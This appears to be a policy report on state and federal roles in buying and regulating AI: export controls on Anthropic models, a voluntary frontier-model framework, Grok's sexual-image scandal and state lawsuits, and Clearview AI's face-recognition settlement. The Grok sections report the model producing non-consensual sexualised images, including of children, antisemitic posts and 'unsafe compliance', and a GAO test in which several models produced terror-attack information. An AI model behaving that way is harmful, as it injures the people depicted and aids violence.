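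Some people suspected that the order was a continuation of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But two weeks later the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back its newest models, so a grudge against Anthropic now seems a less complete explanation than it did in mid-June.

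### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Kessler told the committee that such letters also do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One, 15 CFR 744.22, restricts exports for military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. It fits the restriction badly because Commerce restricted foreign nationals of every country and identified no military-intelligence use. The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

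Even a valid control on the models would apply only to exports, and it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as one. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would probably be a release, but an ordinary user receives only answers to prompts. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

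Commerce has two possible answers. The first is that users can "distil" a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies, so access may eventually give away much of what the weights contain. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version a computer runs, which is also possible with enough labour, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. Rozenshtein suggests the second answer, that some of a model's replies might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop something like a cyberattack tool. But Commerce required a licence for the models and did not single out any kind of reply.

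Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face, and the Harvard Law Review essay finds the order's basis "novel and uncertain". In both analyses, the government's case is strongest for the model weights. State agencies use Claude remotely and never hold the weights, so the order's legal basis is weakest as applied to them.

Others raised the same points. On 18 June, members of the House wrote to ask Commerce whether it would extend the controls to other developers and, if so, whether it would make a proper rule first (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued in Washington on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

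### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", including major companies and government agencies, to use it, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). His letter did not deal with Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The public still could not use that safer model for a few days.

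Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The company accepted that the classifier would also block more harmless coding and debugging requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

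Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, so a state that builds on Fable 5 now relies on an arrangement between Anthropic and the federal government.

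### Which models California bought

California's contracts took effect on 29 June, the day before Commerce lifted the controls, according to the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026). Newsom announced the deal the same day, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). The announcement called the product "Claude" and mentioned a discounted price per seat, but named no model version. The state's rules for the purchasing scheme don't name one either, and refer buyers to each supplier's contract and user instructions, which determine what a seat includes.

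On 29 June nobody could use Fable 5, and only approved partners could use Mythos 5, so an ordinary California department could have used only Anthropic's other models, such as Opus 4.8. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* contrasted the federal limits on Anthropic's most advanced models with Newsom's expansion of "the same technology". That phrase fits the company's products in general, but Commerce had not restricted the models California could buy that day. Once Fable 5 returned, Anthropic included it in some business plans for a limited share of weekly use, and the announcements did not exclude state employees.

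Most of the state's work does not need the newest model. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* sets rules for low-risk office tasks, such as drafting, summarising and translation. An executive-branch department with a high-risk use must consult the technology department before buying.

Cybersecurity is the exception because the technology department and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services use Claude to find and patch flaws in state software, and the federal government worries about the hacking ability of new models. In June, Anthropic also launched a $15 million cyber-defence programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and California and Texas were the first to join, according to StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price*. If Commerce withdrew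 another model over its ability to find vulnerabilities, state defenders could no longer use it to find their own.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for such models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with federal officials. The public could wait longer than 30 days. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

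OpenAI soon gave an example of what voluntary cooperation could mean. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it confirmed on 26 June that it would release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group vetted by the government. It added that it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". The administration had asked for the staggered release, according to reports cited in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

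Critics on the right and left concluded that the United States now had a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof that the order had set up involuntary preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only". Before either event, Just Security had argued that the president could not lawfully create a permit system without statutory authority, and that his order invoked none. Four days later, Commerce did invoke a statute, but against only one company.

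The administration says that joining the framework is voluntary, and a company that declines breaks no rule. It presents the framework as a balance between American leadership in AI and the security of critical infrastructure. But when a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal", meaning that BIS could restrict a model whose developer stayed outside the framework. After that reply, a developer of a model with strong hacking abilities can hardly treat the framework as optional. "Licensing in practice" is a reasonable name for this arrangement, although a licensing law would normally include published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal.

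The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and its criteria were still secret on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. American states also cannot tell whether a developer has promised not to show them a model early.

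### What the states get from it

Section 3 of the order, which covers the framework, does not mention the states. It gives them no early access to models, no notice that a model is under review and no test results. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the benchmarking process is classified.

Section 2 of the order has one provision for states, which directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, among others, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A state might also become a trusted partner, since the order doesn't rule it out. Both depend on federal discretion, and under section 5 nobody can enforce the order in court.

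A state that had planned to use a covered model could learn of a delay from the news. It could protect itself to some extent with a contract in which the supplier promises prompt notice of any federal restriction, continued access to an older model, and a refund for what the state cannot use. But the supplier could not promise to keep a model running against a federal order.

### Federal money as a second route

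The federal government can also influence a state's choice of supplier by refusing to pay for certain products, as it has done with Chinese telecommunications equipment. In section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and video and radio equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera for certain uses. It also barred agencies from letting loan or grant money pay for such equipment. Under 2 CFR 200.216, a state, city or university that accepts a federal grant may not spend the money on the listed equipment, or on a system in which that equipment is a substantial or essential component.

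Congress treated contractors more harshly than grant recipients. A company that uses the listed equipment in a substantial way can lose its federal contracts even if the equipment has nothing to do with those contracts. A grant recipient only has to avoid spending federal money on the equipment, and may in principle buy it with its own funds.

The value of this freedom depends on the federal share of a project's cost. The federal government normally pays 90 per cent of the cost of designing, developing and installing a state's Medicaid claims and information systems, and 75 per cent of the cost of running them. Suppose a state plans a $10 million system at the 90 per cent rate, and a rule like section 889 lists an AI vendor and applies to Medicaid.

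| The state's choice | Federal government pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an unlisted vendor | $9 million | $1 million |
| Keeps the listed vendor for a separate $1 million module | $8.1 million | $1.9 million |
| Keeps the listed vendor's model as an essential component of the whole system | Nothing | $10 million |

In the middle case, the state pays the full $1 million for the module and 10 per cent of the remaining $9 million, so keeping its preferred vendor costs an extra $900,000. In the last case, the extra cost is $9 million, and the state pays ten times what it had planned. The state's cost would therefore depend largely on whether the model was an essential component. A chatbot that helps staff search a manual could be a separate module, but a model that reads every claim would be hard to treat as one.

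The matching rate also makes switching cheap for the state. If switching to an unlisted vendor added $2 million to the project's price, the state would pay only $200,000 of the increase. In the middle case, keeping the listed vendor would save the state money only if the alternative added more than $9 million. Although a state could easily afford to disagree with Washington about an ordinary software subscription, few would do so over a Medicaid system.

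Such a condition would probably be constitutional if Congress stated it clearly in a statute. The state would lose money for one project but keep the rest of its Medicaid funds, a much smaller threat than the one the Supreme Court found coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius*.

No federal rule of this kind for AI vendors appears to exist or to have been formally proposed as of early December 2026. The Secretary of War could not simply add Anthropic to the section 889 list, which covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment and lets him add only companies he reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government. The Pentagon's designations of Anthropic do not restrict grants. Trump's December 2025 order would attach conditions to some federal money, but they concern a state's AI laws, not its choice of vendor. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, was aimed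 at federal agencies' own use of AI from countries such as China.

California's health department, which runs the country's largest state Medicaid programme, already uses Claude in its internal work. At present, this does not put its federal funding at risk.

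## Grok: bought by federal agencies, investigated by California

In January 2026 California's attorney general ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop producing sexual images of people without their consent. By then the General Services Administration (GSA) had been offering xAI's chatbot, Grok, to every federal agency for nearly four months. Here the federal government was the buyer and California objected, the reverse of their positions on Claude. California's action against xAI was law enforcement, though, rather than a purchasing decision like the one it made on Claude.

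xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### The federal purchases

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, similar in size to its contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The GSA took longer to reach an agreement with xAI. Also in July, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a software update. *Wired*'s sources believed that the GSA had dropped a planned agreement because of the posts.

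The GSA then tested the model before buying it. The agency's AI safety team and a group of data scientists examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the antisemitic output, tested for systematic bias and looked for the cause, according to a GSA official in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The chief data officer's office concluded that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. The official did not mention any test of image generation, which became the problem three months later.

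On 25 September the GSA (2025) announced a price of $0.42 per agency for 18 months, until March 2027. The agreement covers Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, and xAI promised to provide engineers to help agencies adopt them. Agencies had previously paid $25.67 per person for 501 to 750 licences, according to Washington Examiner's *GSA announces deal with Musk’s xAI for heavily discounted access*, so 600 licences would have cost about $15,400. The offer is open only to federal buyers, so California could not have used it, although the GSA opens some of its other technology contracts to states.

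The GSA was selling Grok to agencies but did not offer it on USAi, its own platform where federal employees try out different models. The main reason was safety, according to people quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Early in 2026, officials had staff add xAI's logo to the platform, but it still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

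The Department of War went further, announcing on 22 December 2025 that Grok would join GenAI.mil early in 2026. Hegseth said in January that it would go live that month, but according to the department it went live only on 31 August 2026, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified information. By then 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil.

ChatGPT also had a long wait and joined the platform on the same day as Grok, so the delay does not prove that the Pentagon had second thoughts about Grok's safety. Grok also had an advantage over Claude, since xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic refused. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put models from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and others on its classified networks, according to a July letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

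### The images and the states' response

xAI gave all users of Grok tools for generating and editing images in December 2025. People soon found that they could take an ordinary photograph of a woman or a child and have Grok undress the person in it. Because X integrates Grok, the results often appeared there in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eight days, around 23,000 of them showing children. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok.

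xAI first limited the image tools to paying customers. Late on 14 January it announced restrictions on image editing for all users, Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026) reported. The changes were meant to stop people from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. xAI also blocked such images in places where they are illegal. What a user could make therefore depended partly on local law.

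Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had opened an investigation earlier that day. Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, which usually comes before a lawsuit. He told CalMatters (2026) that he appreciated the steps xAI had taken but was not satisfied with them. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists his demands that the company stop creating and distributing sexually explicit images of people who had not consented, stop helping others to do so, and stop producing any sexual images of minors. Bonta gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing about these demands. Other attorneys general also wrote to the company in a joint letter.

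California does not appear to have sued xAI, fined it or settled with it by early December 2026. The first state lawsuits over the images to draw national attention came from Virginia and Oregon, which filed separate but coordinated cases against SpaceX, X and the former xAI on 23 November. Both states want civil penalties, the return of illegal profits and court orders against the practices, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

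Virginia alleges that xAI left out safeguards that most major developers use. It cites xAI's published instructions for Grok, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words like "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was under age. It also disputes the value of the January changes, arguing that limiting the tools to paying customers "simply made that generation profitable" and that users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. Virginia and Oregon say that Grok can still produce such images and advises users on how to get around its limits. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) notes that the two states' complaints draw heavily on news reports.

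The company's account is different. In a statement quoted in Rankin (2026), *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok. It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police. It wants the authorities to prosecute those users. No court has yet decided between these accounts.

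### What the state laws require

The states relied on laws that apply to everyone. None of them mentions Grok or government suppliers.

| Law | What it forbids | What xAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code section 1708.86 | Creating or disclosing sexually explicit digital images of real people without their consent, or helping others to do so | Keep Grok from making such images |
| California Penal Code section 311 and those that follow it | Producing or distributing sexual images of minors, including AI-generated ones | Keep them out of Grok and off X |
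| California Penal Code section 647(j)(4) | Distributing intimate images of identifiable people without consent | Refrain from spreading such images |
| California Business and Professions Code section 17200 | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Run its business without breaking other laws |
| Virginia and Oregon consumer protection statutes | Misleading consumers about a product | Describe its safeguards truthfully |

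Under Section 17200, a breach of almost any other law can count as an unlawful business practice, so Bonta can base a civil case on the criminal statutes without prosecuting anyone.

California's strengthened law on deepfake pornography took effect two weeks before Bonta's letter, but it covers only nudity and sexual conduct. Many of the Grok images showed adults in bikinis or underwear, which can be humiliating without being sexually explicit in the legal sense. According to one analysis that Bonta cited, more than half of 20,000 Grok images from the week after Christmas showed people in minimal clothing. To enforce the law, California would have to separate the explicit images from the others.

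A California case against xAI would also have to deal with the argument that users are to blame. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides, and it overrides conflicting state laws. xAI could argue that the user who requests a picture from Grok is its author, but that is hard to maintain when xAI's own model generated it. The argument is stronger for X's role in circulating pictures that users made and posted.

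Virginia and Oregon avoid much of this difficulty by suing over what the company told consumers. If xAI falsely announced that it had stopped edits to pictures of real people, then xAI itself made the false statement. Virginia's claim has a weakness too, because a company can comply with a law against misleading consumers by admitting that its safeguards are poor. California's laws would forbid the images even if the company admitted this.

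The size of any penalty will depend on how a court counts violations. Virginia asks for $2,500 for each wilful violation, so if the court counted ten misleading statements, the penalty would be $25,000. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* mentions millions of Virginians with X accounts, and one violation for each of a million accounts would make the penalty $2.5 billion.

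### Why the federal contracts did not protect xAI

A company that sells to the federal government must normally obey the laws of the states where it does business. The GSA's agreement with xAI sets a price and terms for agencies. It does not give xAI the right to produce sexual images for the public, and it is not a federal law that could preempt California's. xAI can obey California's laws and still supply Grok to every agency that wants it.

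The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. State laws that punish the same conduct do not obstruct the Act's goal. Trump's order of December 2025 requested a draft federal law to override state AI rules, but the draft was supposed to leave child safety laws alone. xAI has sued Colorado over a law written specifically for AI, but California, Virginia and Oregon relied on rules that would apply equally to a photographer or a website.

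Intergovernmental immunity does not help xAI either, because Bonta's case against the company would be the same if no federal agency had bought Grok.

California cannot regulate the federal government's own use of Grok. The Energy Department was testing Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, for answering questions, summarising material and drafting documents. Bonta could not order the department to stop, require a state safety certificate for the laboratory's software or fine federal employees for using Grok in their work. But a private contractor runs the laboratory, and it is harder to say how much of the federal government's immunity contractors share. The same question arises over Clearview AI.

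A court order against xAI could still affect federal users indirectly. If Virginia won and xAI retrained the model behind all its products, federal agencies would receive the retrained model too. The government would probably have to accept that, as it accepts higher prices when a state raises costs for every business. An order to alter the version that xAI built for the Pentagon would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because it would interfere with how the government works. xAI sells that version separately, so a court could easily exclude it from an order.

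California could also decline to buy Grok. In March, Newsom asked his departments to consider excluding privacy violators from state contracts. Such a rule could keep out xAI, but only after a court had ruled against the company.

### What federal buyers did after January

No federal agency appears to have publicly paused its use of Grok because of the images, but two agencies had internal doubts. In February The Wall Street Journal reported that a GSA team studying AI had sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The team wrote that the failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok did what users asked too readily when nothing else filtered its answers. Futurism reported that the concerns reached the head of the GSA.

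Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, defended the purchase, saying the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok in its catalogue of approved products. At the Pentagon, the team led by Matthew Johnson, the chief of responsible AI, had circulated memos questioning whether Grok met government standards. Johnson resigned that month, partly over such concerns, according to people familiar with the matter. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department was "excited" to have xAI and looked forward to deploying Grok.

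Some doubts about Grok predated the images. The National Security Agency reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok because it found that the training data was hard to trace, the guardrails were weak and the company had not done enough to test its own system by attacking it. These judgments predate Grok 4, so they do not show that the GSA's more favourable finding in 2025 was wrong. But later reviewers also found Grok unusually susceptible to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the information a model learns from.

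J. B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen thinks the government ignored its own rules. Guidance from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it and stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks. Branch's main example in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (2026) is the Livermore pilot, which was under way although the Energy Department listed its testing and impact assessment as in progress. An essay on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, goes further and argues that agencies must suspend Grok until they complete a full review.

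The legal duty is less clear than that, because the strictest requirements apply to AI that strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety, and a tool for summarising documents may fall outside them. The guidance also exempts national security systems, which would include Grok on the Pentagon's classified networks. Branch has a stronger case for asking for an explanation, since an agency that had reconsidered Grok and decided to keep it could have said so and given its reasons.

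Federal buyers can defend the purchase on the grounds that they bought a text model for staff who work inside a closed system, while the scandal concerned a public image tool connected to a social network. A Pentagon employee who uses Grok to compare suppliers is unlikely to cause the kind of harm Bonta was investigating. Officials also found Grok good at playing an adversary in war games, and a Pentagon official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that having several suppliers prevents dependence on one. But the scandal was also evidence about how xAI decides when a product is safe enough to release, and a federal buyer relies on that judgment each time the company updates the model. The GSA team's finding about unguarded configurations suggests the problem was not limited to images.

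### What each government could learn from the other

The states' evidence was public, so federal buyers could hardly have missed it. Senator Elizabeth Warren also raised it directly with the Pentagon in a 15 March letter to Hegseth, published by her office, which cited the abuse images alongside the GSA's and the NSA's concerns. There is no sign that Bonta's office sent its findings to the GSA or that the GSA asked for them. There is also no public record of what xAI told Bonta within the five days he gave it, which might have interested a federal buyer more than the press reports did.

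Much less information went from federal agencies to the states. The NSA's review was classified, and the GSA's report became known only because people inside the government described it to a newspaper. Virginia is trying to prove that xAI knew its safeguards were weak, and a federal team's finding of "unsafe compliance" could be useful evidence if the team had tested a comparable version. A state can request such a report under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold classified material and internal deliberations. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, did publish a test in which Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Any state purchasing office can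 use that result, though it doesn't cover images.

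## Clearview AI: barred from Illinois agencies, used by federal immigration officers

A May 2022 court order forbids Clearview AI, a New York company, to give Illinois agencies, including the Chicago police, access to its face-recognition service. The order expressly allows federal immigration officers in the same city to use it.

A user uploads a picture of a face, and Clearview's software converts it into a facial vector, a string of numbers describing the face's geometry. The software then searches its database for similar vectors and returns the likely matches with the web pages they came from, which often name the person. Clearview built the database by copying pictures from social media and other public websites without asking the people in them, and it now advertises more than 60 billion images. A police force's own gallery mostly contains people it has arrested, but Clearview's database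 may include anyone whose picture was posted publicly, even by a friend.

### The Illinois biometric law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, applies to private companies. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It may not sell or otherwise profit from these scans. The act does not count photographs as biometric identifiers, so the case against Clearview concerned the vectors it extracted from the pictures it copied.

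Anyone whose rights a company has violated can sue. The company owes $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater, for a negligent violation, and at least $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Under an August 2024 amendment, repeatedly collecting the same person's scan by the same method counts as one violation. If Clearview had scanned a hundred pictures of one woman, she could recover at most $5,000 unless her actual losses were higher. A company that negligently scanned 100,000 residents would still owe $100 million.

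State and local agencies are not "private entities" under BIPA, and section 25(e) exempts their contractors "when working for" them. Illinois police could therefore have used Clearview without violating the act, and Clearview maintains that the exemption covers its present business. An Illinois appellate court has since read the exemption narrowly in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services*, holding that a government contract does not give a company blanket immunity, according to LexBlog. That reading makes it harder for Clearview to claim the exemption, because the company collects faces for all its customers at once, before any particular agency asks for a search.

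### The 2022 settlement

In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Illinois branch and four other groups sued Clearview in an Illinois court. Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected what it did. In August 2021 the court refused to dismiss the case because it found BIPA's limits on Clearview's speech no greater than Illinois needed to protect its citizens' privacy and security, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Clearview and ACLU Reach Settlement to Limit Access to Photo Database* (2022).

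The two sides settled the following spring, and the judge signed a consent order on 11 May 2022. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge made no final decision on the merits. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* sorts Clearview's possible customers as follows:

| Customer | May Clearview give it access? | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals anywhere in the country | Only where BIPA would allow it, for example with written consent | Permanently, unless the law changes |
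| Illinois state and local agencies and their contractors | No | 11 May 2027 |
| Private companies in Illinois | No, even where BIPA would allow it | 11 May 2027 |
| Agencies of other states | Yes | No limit |
| Federal agencies, "even those in Illinois" | Yes | No limit |

The settlement is stricter for Illinois police than the statute because Clearview gave up the contractor exemption within the state for five years, as the ACLU explained in *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*. The settlement was between Clearview and six private organisations, with no police department or state official as a party. Only those organisations can enforce it, not the state's attorney general.

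The bar on Illinois agencies ends in May 2027, and unless the legislature acts, the state's police can start buying the service then. The six groups have promised not to sue Clearview again over the same practices, and they can ask the court to relax that promise only if a new law restricts sales to Illinois agencies.

Two terms of the settlement may also affect federal searches. Illinois residents can send Clearview a photograph and ask it to block results that show them, and until 2027 the company has to filter out pictures whose location data place them in Illinois. Neither term makes an exception for federal users, though Clearview could cite a general clause under which nothing in the agreement limits its work with federal agencies. The filter probably misses many pictures, since websites often remove location data from uploaded photographs.

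### Federal purchases

Two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), have bought Clearview's service:

| Date | Buyer | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | ICE | $224,000 | Child exploitation cases and other criminal investigations |
| June 2025 | CBP, for two Border Patrol sectors | $30,000 (Spokane) and $15,000 (Yuma) | Border Patrol use |
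| September 2025 | ICE | $3.75 million at first, up to $9.2 million | Child sexual exploitation cases and assaults on officers |
| February 2026 | CBP, for intelligence staff | $225,000 for 15 licences | "Tactical targeting" and analysis of networks |

The 2020 figure comes from Biometric Update's *Clearview AI wins biometrics contract with U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, and the September 2025 figures come from 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Face Recognition*. The first year of the larger ICE contract ended on 4 September 2026, and ICE had options to continue for another year. According to Kimery (2026), *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, the Bureau of Indian Affairs was also using Clearview months before it gave notice that it wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations.

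ICE's stated purposes are narrower than immigration enforcement in general. Few people would object to identifying abused children, but "assaults on officers" could include accusations against people who protest at immigration raids. CBP's contract is broader and covers identifying and vetting people its officers encounter.

CBP states in its AI inventory that it takes no enforcement action based solely on a Clearview lead, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. The February contract also anticipates a privacy review. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* found no published privacy assessment specific to Clearview, but DHS does not normally publish the first stage of such a review, so that stage may have taken place.

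### What local police can get from federal partners

Suppose a Chicago detective and an ICE investigator are working on the same child abuse case. The detective has a picture of a suspect but cannot run it through Clearview. If she sends it to the investigator and he replies with a name, Clearview has given access only to ICE, which the order permits. The order binds only Clearview, and it restricts access to the database but does not mention search results. The ACLU could argue that a regular arrangement like this amounts to indirect free access, and the court kept the power to interpret its order.

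The order is less clear about Illinois officers who serve on federal task forces. Clearview may not give accounts to individual employees of Illinois agencies, even for official work, but it may serve federal agencies without restriction. An Illinois detective on an ICE task force falls under both rules. The cautious course is to ask a federal colleague to run the search.

CBP's contract requires Clearview to report each user's name and agency every month, along with the number of searches. An Illinois officer's account would appear in these reports, but a search that a federal officer ran for an Illinois detective would look the same as the federal officer's other searches.

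Local police could also get face recognition through ICE, which wants to give its own tool to thousands of officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026). The Clearview order does not cover that tool, and BIPA does not apply to police departments.

Illinois could close these gaps by forbidding its police to request federal face searches or accept federal tools. It already limits their help with immigration enforcement. The Trump administration sued over those limits, but Judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed the case in July 2025, holding that the Constitution protects the limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chicago Wins Dismissal of Trump Suit Over Sanctuary City Policy* (2025).

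### Could a state forbid the federal use?

Illinois has much less power over ICE than over its own police. It cannot apply BIPA to a federal agency, so it would have to act against Clearview instead. Federal contractors like Clearview must generally follow state law, unless the law discriminates against the federal government or gives the state control over federal operations.

A state law against selling face recognition to federal immigration agencies would almost certainly fail under *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Hanford case, because it would discriminate against the federal government. Washington State argued that Congress had consented to its law, citing a federal statute that lets states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal land, but the Supreme Court did not find that statute clear enough. A state that banned sales to ICE would probably have no statute to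 cite.

Illinois could instead ban the sale of face recognition to everyone. California tried a similarly general ban on private detention. Its 2019 law, AB 32, barred anyone from operating a private detention facility in the state, and the GEO Group, which ran two such facilities for ICE, challenged it. A district judge mostly sided with California, but the Ninth Circuit ruled against the state 8 to 3 in September 2022, according to Daily Journal's *State ban on private prisons violates Supremacy Clause, Circuit rules* (2022).

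In *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the Ninth Circuit majority that the California law would have forced ICE to change its whole approach to detention in the state, giving California a "virtual power of review" over federal detention decisions. ICE relied almost entirely on private facilities there, and Congress had left that choice to the agency. The majority relied on both intergovernmental immunity and preemption.

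A ban on face recognition would interfere less with ICE's work than AB 32 would have. ICE needs a building to hold detainees, but it can search Clearview's database from another state, and it has other ways of identifying people. The ban would still let a state overrule a federal agency's choice of contractor, though, and the *GEO Group* majority objected to AB 32 for that as well as for the upheaval it would cause. A court would probably exempt sales to federal agencies and leave the rest of the ban in force. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, where judges may consider *GEO Group* but do not have to follow it.

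A general privacy rule has a better chance in court because it governs how a company treats residents, not which customers it serves. BIPA is mostly such a rule, but its exemption for contractors mentions only "a State agency or local unit of government". If that leaves out federal contractors, a company may scan faces without consent for the Chicago police but not for ICE, which looks like discrimination against the federal government. In *Dawson v. Steager* (2019), the Supreme Court struck down a West Virginia tax exemption that covered some retired state law enforcement officers but not a retired federal marshal. Illinois could reply that BIPA treats ICE's contractors like every other private business. If the exemption includes federal contractors, BIPA does not restrict Clearview's work for ICE.

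Illinois could repeal the exemption and require its own contractors to get consent too. Clearview could not realistically get consent from everyone in its database, so it would have to remove the faces of Illinois residents, and federal officers could no longer find them there. A court would then have to decide whether the federal government was bearing a burden shared by every customer, which is allowed, or whether Illinois had in effect imposed another AB 32.

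Congress does not face these obstacles. In February 2026, Senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban ICE and CBP from using face recognition and require them to delete the data they have collected.

### Illinois's lawsuit over face scanning

Illinois has also tried to hold federal officers to federal law. On 12 January 2026 the state and the city of Chicago sued DHS over Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration campaign that began in the Chicago area in September 2025. Among other things, they objected to Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares scans of faces and fingerprints with the department's own databases, not Clearview's.

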